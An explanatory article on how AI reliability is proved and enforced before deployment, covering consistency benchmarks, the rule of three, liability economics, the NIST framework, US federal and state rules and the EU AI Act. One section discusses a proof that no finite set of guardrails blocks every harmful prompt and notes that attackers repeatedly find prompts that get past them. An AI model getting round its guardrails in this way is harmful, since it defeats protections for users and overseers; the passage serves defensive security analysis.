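# Guidelines for proving AI systems reliable and trustworthy before deployment, and how they are enforced

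## What it means to prove a system reliable before use

Guidelines for proving artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable are the laws, technical standards and voluntary recommendations that set out what an organisation should show about a system before people depend on it. They cover software that ranks job applicants, reads medical scans, drives cars or answers questions from the public. Some are only advice, while others carry fines or keep a product off the market until a public authority approves it. Most put duties on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market (usually called the "developer" in American laws), or on the deployer, an organisation such as an employer or hospital that uses the system in its own work.

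Under any such guideline, testers can try a system on only a limited number of cases, so someone has to judge how well the results carry over to the far larger number that users bring to it.

### Reliability, validity, robustness and trustworthiness

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance, takes most of its vocabulary from international standards. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. So a program that reads X-rays correctly for a year on one hospital's machines has proved reliable only for that year and those machines, and a buyer with different machines learns little from the result.

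The same document defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A hiring program that gives the same applicant the same score every time is reliable, but it is not valid if the score is unrelated to how well people later do the job. Tests can also lack validity. For example, a test made up of textbook images does not measure how a program will read blurred ones.

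Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", which for NIST includes unplanned uses. Trustworthiness is the broadest term and covers all the properties that would justify relying on a system. NIST lists seven, with validity and reliability as the base for the others.

Accuracy is narrower than any of these, and it is the figure developers publish most often. It measures how close a system's results come to the truth, usually averaged over many cases, and a system with a high average can still be unreliable.

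### Accurate on average, unreliable in use

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests for this gap with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants that change the names, wording or layout but not the task. Each of 18 AI models answered every question six times.

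The researchers calculated two figures from those answers. The first is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single answer is right, and the second is the chance that a model gets a whole group right four times, which requires sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. A single wrong answer can lower the second figure sharply. If a model answers a question correctly in five of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is only one in three, which cuts the group's score to a third of what it would otherwise be.

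The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but averaged 86% when all sixteen answers in a group had to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, dropped from 97.8% to 92.4%. Lower-ranked models dropped much more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. Lack of ability explains little of the drop, because nearly every model got at least one answer right in nearly every group.

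Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. The difference matters to deployers because a hospital that knows its software always fails on one type of image can send those images to a doctor, but it can't do the same for errors that come and go.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that average accuracy does not show how consistently a system performs on the same task. They propose a separate score for consistency. Testers run each task several times, record the success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². The result is 0 if the system succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so a reliable system has to be both consistent and right. The group applied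 this and eleven other measures to 15 models working as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy had risen considerably but reliability only a little.

One reasonable objection to the Google test is that people are not perfectly consistent either. Human volunteers, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. They had one try each and never saw the variants, so nobody knows how often a person would get sixteen out of sixteen, or whether a careful person would do better than the models. The results still show that single-try accuracy overstates how dependable these models are.

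Averages also give a harmless slip and a disaster the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues keep the severity of harm out of their overall score because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still look good on average. Older branches of engineering set explicit limits on the worst outcomes. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

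### The rule of three

Suppose a provider tests a system 1,000 times and nothing goes wrong. How low must the failure rate be?

Call the true chance of failure on each use p. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. A small p makes a clean record likely and a large p makes it unlikely. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at 5%, so the largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one for which

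(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. Drug safety specialists apply it to side effects that no trial participant has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods.

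For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3 in 1,000. If people then use the system a million times, the test result is consistent with as many as 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure per million uses, the provider would need three million trials without a failure. Demonstrating the aviation target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. The same calculation, using miles, shows how far driverless cars must travel before a clean record is strong evidence of reliability. One failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 1,000.

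AI providers usually test too few queries to rule out rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while the models in service handle billions a day. Testing can therefore miss a rare failure even if the test queries are a perfect sample of the real ones.

The 3,000 failures are an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic for this reason, and adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. A regulator who added up the upper bounds for ten kinds of failure would get a total that is almost certainly too high. The rule is most useful for identifying claims that a test was too small to support.

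It also rests on three assumptions, and AI systems strain all of them.

The test cases have to be a fair sample of real use. NIST says that accuracy figures should come with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions. Humanity's First Exam deliberately departs from this by including only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so its error rates are a poor measure of performance on everyday requests. A provider that chooses its own test can instead pick easy cases. Developers can also train a model on questions they have already seen, which is why Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge who marks the answers can all change a decision to deploy.

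Independence is harder to check. If Astra's errors in the Google test had fallen at random, a single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have produced sixteen correct answers in a row about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because the errors were concentrated in the same few questions. This clustering raises the score but weakens the evidence, since asking a question again reveals little new. A provider that puts 250 questions to a model four times each has nominally run 1,000 trials. If the model tends to repeat itself, the effective number is closer to 250, and the bound is 1.2% instead of 0.3%. Switching to a different model may help less than hoped, since in one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant.

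Finally, the system people use has to be the one the testers examined, with the same settings. The Google researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main evaluation because the company had already retired it and was sending requests for it to its successor. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92.4% to 74.3% on the sixteen-answer measure when its reasoning effort was turned from the highest level to low. An old test result is weak evidence about a new version or a setting with lower reasoning effort, which is the main argument for post-market monitoring, the collection of evidence on performance and failures after release.

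### Frameworks, standards, audits, certificates and licences

Governments and industry bodies have several instruments for turning such evidence into something that others can rely on, and news reports often confuse them.

A framework organises aims and good practices and leaves each organisation to decide how to meet them. A standard sets requirements or methods in enough detail that two people applying it should reach the same result. The two can overlap. NIST has published a table that matches its framework, item by item, to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. For example, the framework's item on continuous monitoring and periodic review corresponds to the standard's clauses on risk assessment and impact assessment. Other standards cover the technology itself. A draft from ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that jointly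 issue these documents, gives statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI.

An audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria by someone other than the people who built or run it. If the criteria are met, the auditor or another body may issue a certificate, which records that they were met on a certain date. The usefulness of a certificate depends on its criteria. For example, a certificate for good management shows that a company has procedures for handling risk, but it doesn't give a failure rate for any product.

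A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that is otherwise illegal. The authority can attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. It is the only one of the five instruments that by itself keeps an unproven system out of use. The others do so only if a law or a large customer requires them.

### Checking first or paying afterwards

A government could also skip the check, let the system go on sale and make the provider pay for any harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the classic comparison of the two approaches. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal in 1984, identified four conditions that decide between them:

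- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay in full for the harm it might do
- whether it would face a lawsuit at all
- what each method costs to administer

Regulation works better than liability if the regulator is better informed, if the possible harm exceeds what the firm owns, or if victims are unlikely to sue. Liability tends to cost less to administer. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that courts have to act only when somebody has been harmed, whereas a regulator usually has to spend money more often.

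A companion paper puts this into a simple model. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h. Society is best off when the firm minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

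Here q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the firm owns. If a firm owns $20 million, could cause $100 million of harm, and has a 50% chance of being sued, it treats the accident as a $10 million loss. That is a tenth of the actual harm, so the firm spends too little on preventing it.

Regulation in the model is also flawed, because the regulator cannot see how risky each firm is and so sets one standard to suit the average. Low-risk firms then take more care than they should, and high-risk firms take less. Shavell's solution is generally to use both methods, with a standard somewhat lower than regulation alone would need and liability to push the riskier firms beyond it. Liability alone is best only if victims always sue and firms can always pay. If suits are very unlikely or firms' assets are very small, liability adds nothing to regulation.

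Some features of AI favour liability, and others favour regulation before release. A provider normally knows its own system better than any official does, which favours liability, though the rule of three implies that before release the provider may not know the rate of rare failures either. Lawsuits are a weak threat in some of the most common uses; for example, a job applicant whom a program wrongly ranks last may never find out that a program was involved. A provider may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines this problem for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. It discusses compulsory insurance as a remedy, because a premium that reflects risk makes a firm pay regularly for the risk of a remote loss. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm that could never pay for a disaster gains little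 by insuring against one.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives another reason for liability, which is that checks before release cannot reliably predict harms that emerge only once people use a system, so the law also needs to settle who compensates the victims. This is a good argument against relying on checks alone but a much weaker one against having them, and Shavell's model gives a reason to keep both checks and liability.

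### When breaking the rule is cheaper

A duty to prove reliability changes behaviour only if firms have a reason to obey it. In the simplest economic account, a firm that cares only about money complies when the cost of complying is less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

If the required testing costs a provider $200,000 a year, the fine for skipping it is $500,000, and the authority catches one in ten offenders each year, the expected penalty is $50,000 a year. A provider that skips the testing therefore saves an average of $150,000 a year.

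The authority could make the expected fine equal the cost of compliance by catching four offenders in ten, or by raising the fine to $2 million. Shavell's general formula for damages is that an injurer who pays for harm only with probability q should pay the harm divided by q. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. At a one-in-ten chance of detection, a start-up with $1 million in total has an expected loss of at most $100,000, so the authority would also have to double the rate of detection for that firm. It could also make compliance cheaper. If a published standard and a ready-made test cut the cost to $40,000, the original fine and rate of detection would be enough.

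Real firms have other things to lose, such as customers, and an order to withdraw a product can cost far more than a fine. The chance of detection also depends on what inspectors look for. An official can see within minutes that a company has failed to publish a required report. Finding out that a report describes a poor test takes expertise and access to the system. A law that funds only checks for missing reports gives firms a reason to publish them, whether or not the tests are any good. Licensing shifts the burden to the applicant, which must present its evidence before it may operate.

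### Four questions for any rule

Four questions bring out how much a given guideline demands and how likely firms are to meet it.

1. **What must be shown?** It may be a property of the system, such as a low rate of error, or only that the organisation followed a procedure.
2. **By what measure?** A precise answer names the test, the conditions, the pass mark and what counts as a failure. The Google researchers, for example, had to decide whether a refusal to answer was an error, and counted it as one.
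3. **Who checks?** The provider may assess itself, hire an auditor or submit its evidence to a public authority, and whoever checks needs enough access to find a fault.
4. **What follows if it is not shown?** The consequence may be nothing at all, a fine, a lawsuit or a ban on using the system, and its force depends on how often anyone imposes it.

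## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: a voluntary guideline

Congress directed NIST, through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, to write a guide to managing AI risks. The agency asked for public comments in July 2021, circulated two drafts in 2022 and released the final version on 26 January 2023, according to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021). More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The definitions of reliability and validity in the previous section come from the final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is voluntary, and any organisation in any industry may use it.

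### Seven characteristics and four functions

On NIST's list, a trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe, so that it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions
- secure and resilient, so that it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- accountable and transparent, so that people can find out how its makers built it and who made which decisions
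- explainable and interpretable, so that users can learn how it reached a result and what the result means
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

An organisation usually cannot maximise all seven characteristics at once. A more accurate program may be harder to explain, and techniques that protect patients' privacy can make a program less accurate when data are scarce. NIST describes these conflicts but does not rank the characteristics. It says people should use their judgment to choose the metrics for each one and "the precise threshold values for those metrics".

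The framework divides the work into four functions. *Govern* means setting up policies and responsibilities, *map* means establishing what a system is for and whom it could harm, *measure* means testing it, and *manage* means deciding whether to go ahead and what to do about the remaining risks. NIST divides these functions into 72 outcomes, which are short statements of what should be true of the organisation or its system. Measure 2.5 comes closest to requiring proof before use: "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable." The organisation should also document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it developed the system. NIST does not specify a test, a sample size or a pass mark.

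### A triage tool, from policy to release

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a program that reads the notes nurses take when patients arrive in the emergency department and ranks the patients by how soon they need a doctor. Its worst mistake would be to rank someone having a heart attack as able to wait.

Under *govern*, the hospital's leaders take responsibility for the program, train the staff who will use it and plan for breakdowns. They also decide how much risk management it needs. NIST ties that decision to the hospital's "risk tolerance", its readiness to bear risk to reach its goals, so one hospital may plan months of checks and another a week.

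Under *map*, the staff write down which patients the program is for, what harm its errors would cause and when a nurse may overrule it. They should also determine and document the hospital's risk tolerance, including any numerical limit on errors. One hospital might accept one missed emergency in 200, and another only one in 1,000. If a regulator or a professional body has already set a limit, NIST tells organisations to follow it. Otherwise they should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves.

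Under *measure*, the hospital chooses its metrics and tests the program in conditions like those in its emergency department. If the staff run it on the records of 1,000 past patients who turned out to need immediate care, and it ranks every one of them as urgent, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Although both hospitals are following the framework, only the first can treat this result as proof that the program is within its tolerance. The second would need 3,000 such records without a miss.

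NIST leaves the confidence level to the hospital, as it does the tolerance. It asks for measures of uncertainty but doesn't set a level; the rule of three uses 95%. The hospital also chooses who does the checking. NIST recommends independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a colleague from another team is enough. If the hospital decides not to measure one of the characteristics, it should document the gap.

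Under *manage*, the hospital decides whether to switch the program on. It can respond to a serious risk by reducing it, avoiding it, transferring it to someone else (such as an insurer) or accepting it. It should record any remaining risk, monitor the program in use and be able to turn it off. NIST says an organisation should stop developing and deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring, but the hospital itself judges whether the risks are unacceptable.

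### Can anyone fail it?

Organizations set their own risk tolerance under the framework, which makes it difficult, though not impossible, to fail. A hospital that claims to follow the framework but has never written down a risk tolerance is plainly not following it, and an outsider could tell from its files. But no outsider has a right to see those files, and a hospital that sets a very high tolerance has still done everything NIST asks.

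NIST allows organisations to carry out the framework's functions in any order once they have a governance structure, so a company can run its tests first and then choose a risk tolerance that fits the results. To rule this out, a customer can ask for a risk tolerance dated before the tests.

NIST has several reasons for the flexibility. Acceptable risk depends on the use, and an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender would be intolerable in a program that ranks emergency patients. Experts have not agreed on how to measure many of the characteristics, and companies can game a crude metric. Laboratory results may not carry over to real settings. NIST also thinks that trying to eliminate risk entirely can backfire by diverting resources from the worst risks.

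*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a NIST draft from August 2026, makes a similar case. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The draft proposes a four-stage method for each organisation to design its own assessment. Each assessment is a set of "events", a little like those in an athletics competition, which produce data on whatever the organisation wants to know. NIST argues that people use AI in too many ways for one fixed test to suit them all.

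These are good reasons to set different pass marks for different uses, but weaker reasons to set none for a particular use such as emergency triage, where the harm is well understood and hospitals face much the same problem. The aviation target in the previous section shows that officials can set a number for a single field. However, NIST publishes guidance and does not license hospitals or their software, so another body would have to enforce any pass mark NIST set.

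There is little evidence that adopting the framework changes what organisations do. In 2023 NIST said that measuring whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy was future work, and encouraged users to check whether they had become better at managing risk. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself give an organisation the right incentives. A company's announcement that it has adopted the framework is therefore weak evidence about its products. Its test results, its risk tolerance and the date it set that tolerance would be much stronger evidence.

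### Profiles, a draft standard and a test platform

NIST has since published more specific material, some of which narrows the choices left to organisations. A "profile" applies the framework to one technology, industry or use. The first large one, from July 2024, deals with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, according to *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a summary by a group that commented on the draft. The risks include "confabulation" (a model stating something false as if it were fact), harmful bias, breaches of privacy and information that could help someone build a weapon. The profile gives developers a much better list of things to test than the 2023 text, but organisations still choose the actions that suit their own goals and priorities.

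On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as power and water. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the finished profile will direct operators towards "specific risk management practices to consider". A profile like this would be a natural place for numerical limits, because operators in one industry face similar hazards. However, any limits would be advisory, since operators need only consider the practices.

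At the end of July 2026, NIST released a documentation "zero draft", a text it prepares before a standards body starts work on a subject. The draft contains templates for describing AI models and datasets to the public in a consistent way, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST took comments until 16 September and, after further rounds, plans to offer the final draft to a standards body as the basis for a voluntary standard. If two vendors filled in the same template, the hospital's staff could compare whose patients each program had learned from and how each vendor had tested it. A second zero draft, on testing, was only an outline in March 2026, when NIST (2026) presented its AI work to an advisory committee.

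In July 2026 NIST also launched a test platform, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). It addresses a weakness described in the previous section, that developers may have trained a model on the questions used to test it. According to NIST's road map (2026), one group of volunteers supplies datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task to perform on it, and another group submits models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes a leaderboard that lists each model by name with its score and the uncertainty in that score.

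NIST (2026) announced on 27 July that AITE had begun with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It had results from only one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests, and the pace will depend on its capacity and how many people take part. Hidden data and a neutral tester provide much better evidence than a vendor's own figures. A group of hospitals could in principle offer its triage records as a dataset. But developers don't have to take part, and a model with a poor score can still go on sale. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately tests the most capable general-purpose models, also on a voluntary basis.

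### The revision that has not appeared

On 23 July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST confirms the task in a notice above its *Executive Summary* and describes a revised version as "in progress". In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework among its future work, and its framework page offers version 1.0 for download with a note that it is being revised.

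Version 1.0 is still the current text, although some websites refer to later versions. *NIST AI RMF*, a guide for software developers, describes the four functions of a version 1.1 that does not appear on NIST's pages. Other pages refer to a version 2.0, but *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, found that NIST had published no such version as of May 2026. NIST would number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0, so it may eventually use either number. Before the White House intervened, NIST had planned to hold a formal review with outside comments by 2028.

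NIST's overview page on AI is also now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), which may confuse readers looking for the framework. The page was last modified on 30 September 2026 and still links to the framework and the infrastructure note. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

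The deletions should have little effect on proof of reliability, because Measure 2.5 mentions none of the three subjects. The revisers seem most likely to remove a group of outcomes on diversity in the workforce that manages AI risk, and they may also remove an outcome on the environmental impact of training models. Cutting the advice to break accuracy figures down by segments of the data, which is not on the White House's list, would matter more, because a triage program that is accurate on average may miss far more emergencies among, say, older women.

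### How a voluntary text gains force

Federal agencies have less freedom than private companies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, which Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* explains as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB's examples include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, according to Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says*. The triage program would therefore probably count as high-impact in a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital, but the memo would not apply to a private hospital using the same program.

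The federal hospital must test the program before using it and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the program for harm, train the people who work with it and keep it under human oversight. These duties closely resemble outcomes under *measure* and *manage*, but they are mandatory for agencies. If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

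Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they complied. They can waive the requirements for a particular system, but according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, they must track waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly. This rule is sensible because disclosure lets journalists and members of Congress ask why an agency wants to run an untested system.

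FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, contacted 28 agencies about the deadline. Some had met the requirements, others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some agencies had reclassified systems as no longer "high-impact", so those systems needed neither tests nor a waiver. Reclassifying may be proper if an agency was overcautious at first, but it is also the easiest way to comply, and the agency that benefits makes the decision. FedScoop's inquiry covered whether agencies said they had done the required work, but not the quality of their tests. None of the required practices comes with a pass mark, so the federal hospital would still choose its own limit for missed emergencies.

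State law can also give companies a reason to follow the framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, forbids certain harmful uses of AI. Its safe harbour gives a company a defence against liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online guide, lists other states with similar provisions, including Colorado, whose lawmakers later repealed the act that contained the defence.

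A safe harbour lowers the expected penalty for firms that follow the standard. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of paying a $200,000 penalty, a reliable defence is worth up to $20,000 to it, and it will spend about that much on following the profile. But it is hard to decide what "substantially complies" means when the profile consists of suggestions. A judge would have to decide how many of the 200 actions are enough, and a company with extensive paperwork might look better than one with a safer product. The Texas defence refers to the latest version of the profile, so it would also change if NIST rewrote the profile, without any vote in Texas.

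Contracts can set more exact requirements. NIST warns that a vendor may measure risk differently from its customer and may not reveal how, and it advises organisations to have policies for software that they buy from others. The hospital could turn this advice into a clause that requires the software to miss no more than one emergency in 1,000 on the hospital's own records, and requires the vendor to repeat the test after every update and refund the price if the software fails. Such a clause answers all four questions at the end of the previous section, and a court can enforce it. However, it works only for customers with the expertise to write it and the bargaining power to insist on it. A contract that only requires the vendor to "follow the NIST framework" adds very little, because the framework is hard to fail. A customer who wants a certificate has to look elsewhere, for example to the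 management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

### The 2026 proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, who concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that stop an AI system from carrying out forbidden requests, and attackers write prompts to get past them. NIST presents the proof as a reason to abandon "one and done" security for AI.

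In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) adapts a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, using a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The argument has four steps.

1. A policy against harmful prompts forbids infinitely many of them, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. Pick a large number n and take the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
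3. Now imagine a checker, a program that confirms true statements by verifying proofs of them, and suppose that it could confirm this statement for some forbidden prompt. Someone could then write a search program that runs through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms one, and then outputs that prompt.
4. The search program has to store the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. If n is a million, storing it takes 20 bits. For a large enough n, the search program is shorter than n bits and yet outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, even though it is true.

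Vassilev infers from this that some forbidden prompts will get past any policy. He also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length, and points out that the limits are so high that nobody could test every prompt that fits.

The four steps don't fully support the inference. The checker fails on a statement about the length of programs, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether a prompt is forbidden, which can be much easier. For example, the four steps apply to a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "password", because there are infinitely many such prompts, yet a one-line filter enforces that policy perfectly. Real policies are harder to enforce because they depend on what a prompt means. The stronger support for Vassilev's conclusion is practical. People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and he cites research in which attacks on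 AI agents succeeded almost every time.

NIST's advice does not depend on the theorem. NIST recommends that companies keep searching for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

One-off testing can still be useful, depending on whether anyone is trying to make the system fail. The rule of three assumes that failures turn up by chance in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for a failure and then repeats it. If one prompt in a billion defeats a chatbot's guardrails, ordinary users will hardly ever encounter it, while an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. A few thousand tests without a failure are therefore poor evidence of security. The nurses who write the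 triage program's input have no reason to trick it, so 3,000 emergencies without a miss are good evidence about the version and the kind of patients tested. When the vendor changes the program or different patients start to arrive, that evidence goes out of date and the hospital has to test again, for reasons that don't depend on Gödel's work.

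## The EU AI Act: what a high-risk system must show before sale

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers every provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, including providers based elsewhere. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most other AI. A provider may sell a "high-risk" system only after showing that it meets a set of requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

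Suppose a small company sells software that screens CVs. The software, trained on past hiring decisions, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and passes the top tenth to a recruiter. Its worst error would be to reject well-qualified people, especially if it did so more often in one group than in another.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

In *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, tells providers that before classifying their software they should establish whether it is an AI system and what purpose they have specified for it. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The CV program meets this definition, but a filter that rejects everyone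 without a driving licence because a programmer wrote that rule probably does not. The intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a company's advertising can affect which duties it has.

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. A system falls into this group if it is a product listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that type of product before sale. The list includes toys, lifts and medical devices. Since the 2026 amendments, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Lift software that checks whether anyone is standing between the doors qualifies, but software that sends an empty lift to the busiest floor does not, because it only saves time. The amendments also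 moved machinery to a part of the annex where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The other route depends on how the system is used. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The list also includes systems that rank emergency patients, so it would cover the hospital triage program from the previous section. That program would probably count as a medical device too, and when a system qualifies by both routes, the provider follows the assessment procedure for the product.

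An employer can also become a provider without writing any software. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 gives it the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider normally has to help with documents and technical access. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the terms of use include this restriction, the employer could be responsible for proving things about a model it has no means of examining.

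### The exemption that providers apply to themselves

A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four kinds of task that can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment
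- preparing for an assessment in one of the listed areas

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work, so the CV program is high-risk even if its provider disagrees. A program that only converts CVs into a standard layout could be exempt.

Nobody approves the exemption in advance. The provider writes down its reasoning, registers the system in a public EU database and hands over the reasoning if a national authority asks. The 2026 amendments removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry, so an outsider can still see which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but not why it thinks the system meets that condition. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements, but they first have to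 notice the entry and doubt the classification.

Honest providers may also struggle to classify their systems. In 2023 appliedAI, a German institute that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide on the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study predates the four conditions in the final text, which should settle some of these cases. But the conditions can be unclear too. If a program writes a three-line summary of each CV and the recruiter reads only the summaries, it is hard to say whether the program has only prepared for the assessment or largely made it.

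The Commission was supposed to settle such questions with guidelines and examples by 2 February 2026, but so far it has issued only a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Comments closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The final version will not be binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, a provider that departs from the guidelines would be wise to record why, because national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

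### What the provider has to produce

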